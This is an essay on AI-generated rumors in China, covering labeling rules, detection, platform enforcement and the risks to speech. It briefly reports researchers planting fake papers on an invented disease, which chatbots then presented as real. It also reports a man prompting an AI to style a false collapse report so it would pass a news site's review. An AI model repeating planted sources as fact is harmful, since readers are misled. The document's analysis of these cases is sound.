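Researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden provided better evidence when they invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then presented it as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary. AI tools can also spread false claims when nobody intends to deceive. *New sources of inaccuracy?*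 recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI search summaries presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

Both examples show false information from a web page ending up in an AI answer. The next step, in which people spread that answer and other systems pick it up, is less well documented. For example, a student who asked a chatbot about liability for AI misdiagnosis could be given the "first case" from the Haidian article as a precedent and cite it in an essay, though there's no evidence that anyone did.

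The loop can also start with a chatbot's hallucination instead of a false page. Users have many chances to pass hallucinations on. Wang, Wang and Lin (2025) report in *Over 70% of Chinese University Students Call for AI Improvements* that 97.4 percent of 1,461 Chinese university students surveyed had come across them.

Model collapse is a different problem, though Chinese commentators tend to conflate the two. It is the loss of quality and variety in AI models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare fact, a random sample of a thousand sentences will leave it out about 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't pass it on to the next model. Over several generations, common material replaces unusual material, which can happen even if every sentence is true.

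The rumor loop, by contrast, needs only one false claim and can run within hours, because a system that searches the web can repeat what it finds without being retrained. Correcting or removing the original page early on may stop the loop. This is much harder later because, as China Youth Daily's commentary points out, copies survive in screenshots, reposts and training data.

Model collapse also depends on how developers choose their training data. According to the commentary, the danger applies only to models trained indiscriminately on AI output. Dolezal's team adds that nobody yet knows whether the damage persists when the text comes from many different models, as it does on the web. Graphite says the quality of AI writing is improving rapidly, which would be unexpected if collapse were already under way.

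## Labels, checks before publication and the duties of platforms

In his April 2025 interview with state television, Shen proposed four remedies for rumors like the invented trial. He said that AI-written articles concerning facts must be labeled as AI-written, and that people who repost them must not remove the label. He also said that content should be strictly checked where it first starts to spread, and that everyone should learn enough about AI to judge which of its output is fit to pass on, since people who can't end up spreading rumors, knowingly or not.

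Shen did not say who should do the strict checking. He mentioned it right after saying that people who post something should ask themselves whether AI made it and how it will affect others, so he may have meant a check by the person posting, not by the platform. The difference matters because someone who makes up a story already knows it is false, so only a check by someone else can stop it. No later proposals by Shen on detection or platforms have surfaced.

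Four government agencies had issued the Labeling Measures about a month before the interview, and the program described them just before Shen's remarks. He was therefore mostly supporting existing rules when he spoke about labels.

### What the Labeling Measures require

The official text covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and it gives separate duties to AI providers, platforms, app stores and users.

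Providers add two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that people can readily notice, such as a line at the start or end of a text, a spoken notice in a recording, or a mark on a video's opening frame. Providers must add it where their output could confuse or mislead the public, and it must remain in files that users download, copy or export. An implicit label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. It records that AI made the content, identifies the provider whose tool was used, and gives the item a reference number. In state television's report on the new rules, the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng compared the explicit label to a face and the implicit label to a fingerprint.

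Platforms have to check the metadata of what people upload and put a notice beside it. The wording depends on the evidence.

| What the platform finds | What the notice must convey |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-made | The content is AI-made |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-made |
| Neither, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-made |

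In all three cases, the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, which should help other platforms recognize the file. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and, if so, check their labeling materials. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

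As an exception, a provider may give users output without an explicit label if they ask for it and the user agreement makes them responsible for labeling. The provider must record who received the output and keep that record for at least six months. The user still has to add a label before publishing.

The rules are weakest for written stories, the kind Shen was discussing. In a question-and-answer document published with the Measures, the internet regulator said it had not required hidden marks inside text because they were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Someone can copy a few paragraphs from a chatbot, delete the notice and paste the rest into a post. The pasted text carries no file metadata, so the platform can judge it only by its wording.

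### Labels for facts or labels for everything

Shen's condition about facts makes his rule narrower than the Measures, which require users to declare any AI-made content they post, including fiction. "Land of Machine Memories" would therefore need a label online under the Measures but not under his rule.

Legal experts in the state television report interpreted the users' duty more loosely. They said people who write with AI need no label if they don't harm anyone's rights or the public interest, but must label anything that imitates a celebrity's words or could mislead the public. The article on users contains no such exemption. The experts' version is closer to Shen's rule than to the official text.

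A narrower rule has an advantage, because people will probably stop noticing a notice that appears on a large share of everything online. But somebody has to decide what "concerns facts", and metadata can show where a file came from but not whether its author means it to be believed. In July 2026, according to China's rumor-debunking service, a leading Beijing hospital had to deny a touching AI-written story that several of its nurses had spent ten years paying patients' bills. Whoever wrote such a story could always say it was meant as fiction, so the broader rule seems better, at least for anything that reads like news.

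Shen was stricter than the Measures about reposting. He ruled out any removal of the label, while the Measures forbid only malicious removal. Someone who accidentally crops the label out of a screenshot would therefore break only Shen's rule.

### A false report written to pass review

Labels depend on the honesty of whoever publishes the content, and rumor-makers have no reason to be honest. On July 17, 2025, police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district found an article on a news site claiming that a venue built for the Asian Games had suddenly collapsed, only two years after its completion. The article read like a reporter's account and mentioned that the builder had won the Luban Prize, China's top award for construction quality, which made the supposed collapse more shocking.

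Police contacted the venue, visited it and found nothing wrong. They traced the article to a man surnamed Ma, who admitted publishing it for attention and income. He had told the AI tool to emphasize the feel of on-the-scene reporting so that the article would pass the site's review. Police gave him an administrative penalty.

The case shows a weakness in Shen's third remedy, but it can't show that the Measures failed, because they were not yet in force. The site already checked articles before publication, and Ma got past the check by asking for a certain style. AI can easily satisfy a review that rewards professional-looking prose. Checking the claim itself, by phoning the sports venue, would have exposed the story at once, but a site can't do this for every article it receives. It could do so for a small class of claims, such as a collapse or explosion at a named place, and hold those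 articles until somebody confirms them. This would somewhat delay true reports from witnesses.

Even an honest label may not prevent harm. CCTV's *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026) describes a video that used the cloned face and voice of the actress Wu Yue to sell skin care. The video was labeled as containing AI-generated content, yet the shop recorded more than 16,000 sales of the product, worth roughly 1.3 million yuan. Some of the buyers may never have seen the video. Viewers also bought goods to help "Xiaohai", a poor boy in a series of videos labeled as AI-made. CCTV called such labels a "shield" for people who break the law. In a campaign that began on September 30, 2026, platforms were told not to relax their checks just because a video has a label.

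Labeling content "AI-made" is a poor substitute for labeling it "false" or "unauthorized". Wu's name and face were the misleading part, and an AI label could just as well mean that she had approved a digital version of herself.

### What labels do to readers

Two experiments at Beijing Normal University give a better idea of how people respond to AI labels. The earlier one, from April 2024, is described in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*. Li and Yang showed 800 Chinese participants four short items about health and food: a true and a false news article, and a true and a false advertisement. Half saw a yellow warning sign with the words "Content generated by AI" on each item, and the other half saw no label.

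The label made no significant difference overall to how accurate or credible people found the items, or to their willingness to share them. False news articles scored 4.640 out of 7 for accuracy with the label and 4.638 without it. People were slightly less willing to share true items that had the label. Their willingness to share false news rose slightly with the label, from 4.25 to 4.48, but that rise could be due to chance.

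The researchers recruited the labeled group first and the other group afterward, which is a weaker design than randomly assigning people from one pool. More than nine in ten participants had a university education. People might also respond differently now that they see such labels every day. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a label will make people doubt a false story.

The later experiment, Yan Wenjie and Tan Xinyao's *当 AI 事实检查出错时* (2026), studied warnings attached to AI fact-checks rather than to the news itself. In April 2025, 450 Chinese internet users read four Weibo posts about health, two true and two false. A DeepSeek fact-check followed each post. Two of the fact-checks were right, and two were wrong because the researchers had told the model to reverse its conclusion.

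People largely believed the AI's fact-checks, whether or not they were right. Before reading a fact-check, people judged about half of the posts correctly, no better than chance. A correct fact-check raised their accuracy from 49.8 to 82.3 percent, and a wrong one lowered it from 51.8 to 20.8 percent.

Every fact-check carried a warning, either highlighted at the end of the answer or in gray text at the bottom of the page. Some warnings only advised care, while others also mentioned bias and hallucinations and suggested checking elsewhere. People who saw the highlighted warning did slightly worse overall, at 50.3 percent against 52.8 percent for those who saw the gray text. When the AI wrongly called a true story false, the highlighted warning made people trust the story even less. The more specific wording had the same effect, but it also helped people reject false stories that the AI had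 correctly identified.

Yan and Tan suggest that a clear warning may make the AI look more professional, but they didn't test this explanation. Their experiment compared kinds of label and had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether a label is better than none.

These results also complicate Shen's fourth remedy, which is to teach people to judge AI content. The remedy is sensible, but most people can't assess a medical claim by reading it closely, and asking a chatbot helps only when the chatbot is right. Checking the website or account of the expert or institution named in a story is more practical, because people can do it without knowing whether AI was involved.

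### Detection by eye and by software

People used to catch many AI images by their mistakes, such as the six fingers of the boy in the Shigatse earthquake picture, but these are becoming rarer. Lyu (2026) writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that newer video models no longer produce the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that once revealed fakes, and that voice clones now reproduce pauses and breathing. He expects protection to come mainly from forensic software and cryptographic signatures that record where a file came from.

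Some checks by eye still work on face swaps, but there is no comparable check for written text. When a trainer passed a hand across her swapped face for Beijing Daily's *AI鉴伪，如何“道高一丈”?* (2026), the hand turned half transparent. She thought this test was enough in most cases, although more expensive systems could pass it.

Detection software has to keep up with new generators. A team at RealAI (瑞莱智慧), a company that grew out of Tsinghua's AI research institute, reviews newly released models every week and tries to reproduce how they make content. The company's detector runs each sample many times with slightly different internal settings. If the results agree, the company has more confidence in the verdict. If they differ widely, the sample may come from an unfamiliar generator or mix human and AI work. Unlike a plain yes or no, this gives users a reason to be cautious about doubtful cases.

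The public has weaker tools. The national anti-fraud app can check a suspicious picture, recording or video, but only after the user uploads it, so it doesn't protect anyone automatically during a live call.

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it runs on a whole platform. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people publish 1,000,000 posts and AI made 10 percent of them. The detector catches 90 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

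- It correctly flags 90,000 of the 100,000 AI posts and misses 10,000.
- It wrongly flags 18,000 of the 900,000 human posts.
- Of its 108,000 flags, 18,000 are wrong, or about 17 percent.

The result depends heavily on how common AI posts are. If AI made only 1 percent of the posts, the same detector would produce 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones, so about 69 percent of its flags would be wrong. A correct flag shows only that AI made the post, so most of the 90,000 correctly flagged posts could be recipes and holiday greetings.

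Zhang Xu reports in *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* that soon after the Measures took effect, creators complained that platforms had mistaken their own paintings, articles and videos for AI work, then limited their reach or removed them. Platforms that did so went further than the Measures, which call only for a notice that such content is "suspected" to be AI-made. None of the Measures' fourteen articles sets out how a creator can contest a wrong notice.

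### Checking the claim instead of its origin

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, took a different approach during the 2026 flood season by checking individual rumors against official sources and news media and showing corrections beside related videos. By July 17 it had checked 71 typical disaster rumors and dealt with more than 19,000 posts that repeated them, IT Home reported in *抖音严打AI虚假灾害画面* (2026). That is roughly 270 posts per rumor. Checking a claim is slow, but a platform can do it once and apply the result to every copy.

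Some of Douyin's examples had nothing to do with AI. Accounts had reposted footage of old floods as if it were new, which even a perfect AI detector would not flag. Douyin also reports that it displayed its correction strips over 1.19 billion times, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their minds.

This is probably the most useful form of Shen's strict check, although it comes after publication. It covers false stories that people wrote themselves and leaves harmless AI content alone. It works badly in the first hours after an event, when there may be no reliable information to compare a post with.

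### Compliance and the 2026 campaign

The large platforms quickly added the required labeling tools, Bilibili in late August 2025 and Kuaishou and Douyin in September. Douyin also promised to add labels itself when creators failed to. CCTV reported that by October 2026 the great majority of AI videos had labels, though some people still avoided labeling and platforms still missed some videos. It gave no percentage, and any percentage would be hard to trust because nobody can count the unlabeled AI videos that go undetected.

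Enforcement figures have been large from the start. In February, TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reported that authorities had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. In May, OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written summary, reported the removal of over 98,000 accounts.

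The largest number of removals came from a months-long campaign against the misuse of AI. In September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that the campaign's second phase had led to the removal of more than 5.61 million items and penalties for over 49,000 accounts. Authorities had also acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps.

These numbers measure enforcement activity. The 5.61 million items include violent and vulgar content, material harmful to children, and AI remakes that changed the characters of classics such as *Journey to the West*. The regulator gave no separate figure for rumors. Removals could rise because platforms got better at finding rumors, because people made more of them, or because officials widened the definition. The total includes an unknown number of items removed by mistake, and it doesn't show how many people saw a false story before it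 was removed.

Police figures are much smaller. In the first half of 2026, police handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumors and took action against over 190 people, according to The Beijing News's *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪？* (2026). The case count may be closer to the number of serious cases, but it too depends on what police choose to pursue.

A better test would be to take a random sample of posts each month, have independent reviewers check them, and publish how many false stories the platforms missed and how many legitimate posts they wrongly removed. The regulator's announcement includes nothing of this kind.

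### The risk to true and critical speech

Controls on rumors can also silence criticism, especially when officials decide which criticism is false. MLex (2025) summarizes official examples of AI rumors, which include distortions of government policy and attempts to discredit urban management and market supervision bodies, as well as invented earthquakes. OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes authorities closing accounts over AI stories that they considered false or defamatory and harmful to military morale.

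Those stories may well have been false, but damage to an institution's reputation or morale is not evidence of that, since a true report of misconduct does the same damage. If someone used AI to tidy up an honest complaint about a city inspector, the complaint could be labelled "suspected AI", and readers or moderators might then doubt what it says.

Tracing adds to the risk because an implicit label identifies the provider and the item, and the provider may be able to link that item to an account. This helps catch fraudsters, but it also gives critics who want to stay anonymous reason to worry.

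Supporters of the rules can reasonably reply that a label leaves a post online and applies whatever opinion the post expresses. The Measures also forbid using improper labels to harm other people's rights. The regulator says it aims to help people recognize false information and to reduce the misuse of AI at a reasonable cost. China Youth Daily argues that the goal is to make AI safe enough for wide use, not to restrict it.

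This is a fairly good defense of labeling, but it doesn't cover deletions, account closures or police penalties, which can wrongly remove speech or punish the speaker. It also doesn't address the worry about people who merely repost. The debunking service passes on a police warning that people can be liable for spreading false information on a large scale if they knew, or should have known, that it was false. The Criminal Law provision on false disaster and epidemic reports requires actual knowledge. Under a "should have known" standard, a cautious person might not share a true eyewitness account of an accident until the authorities had confirmed it.
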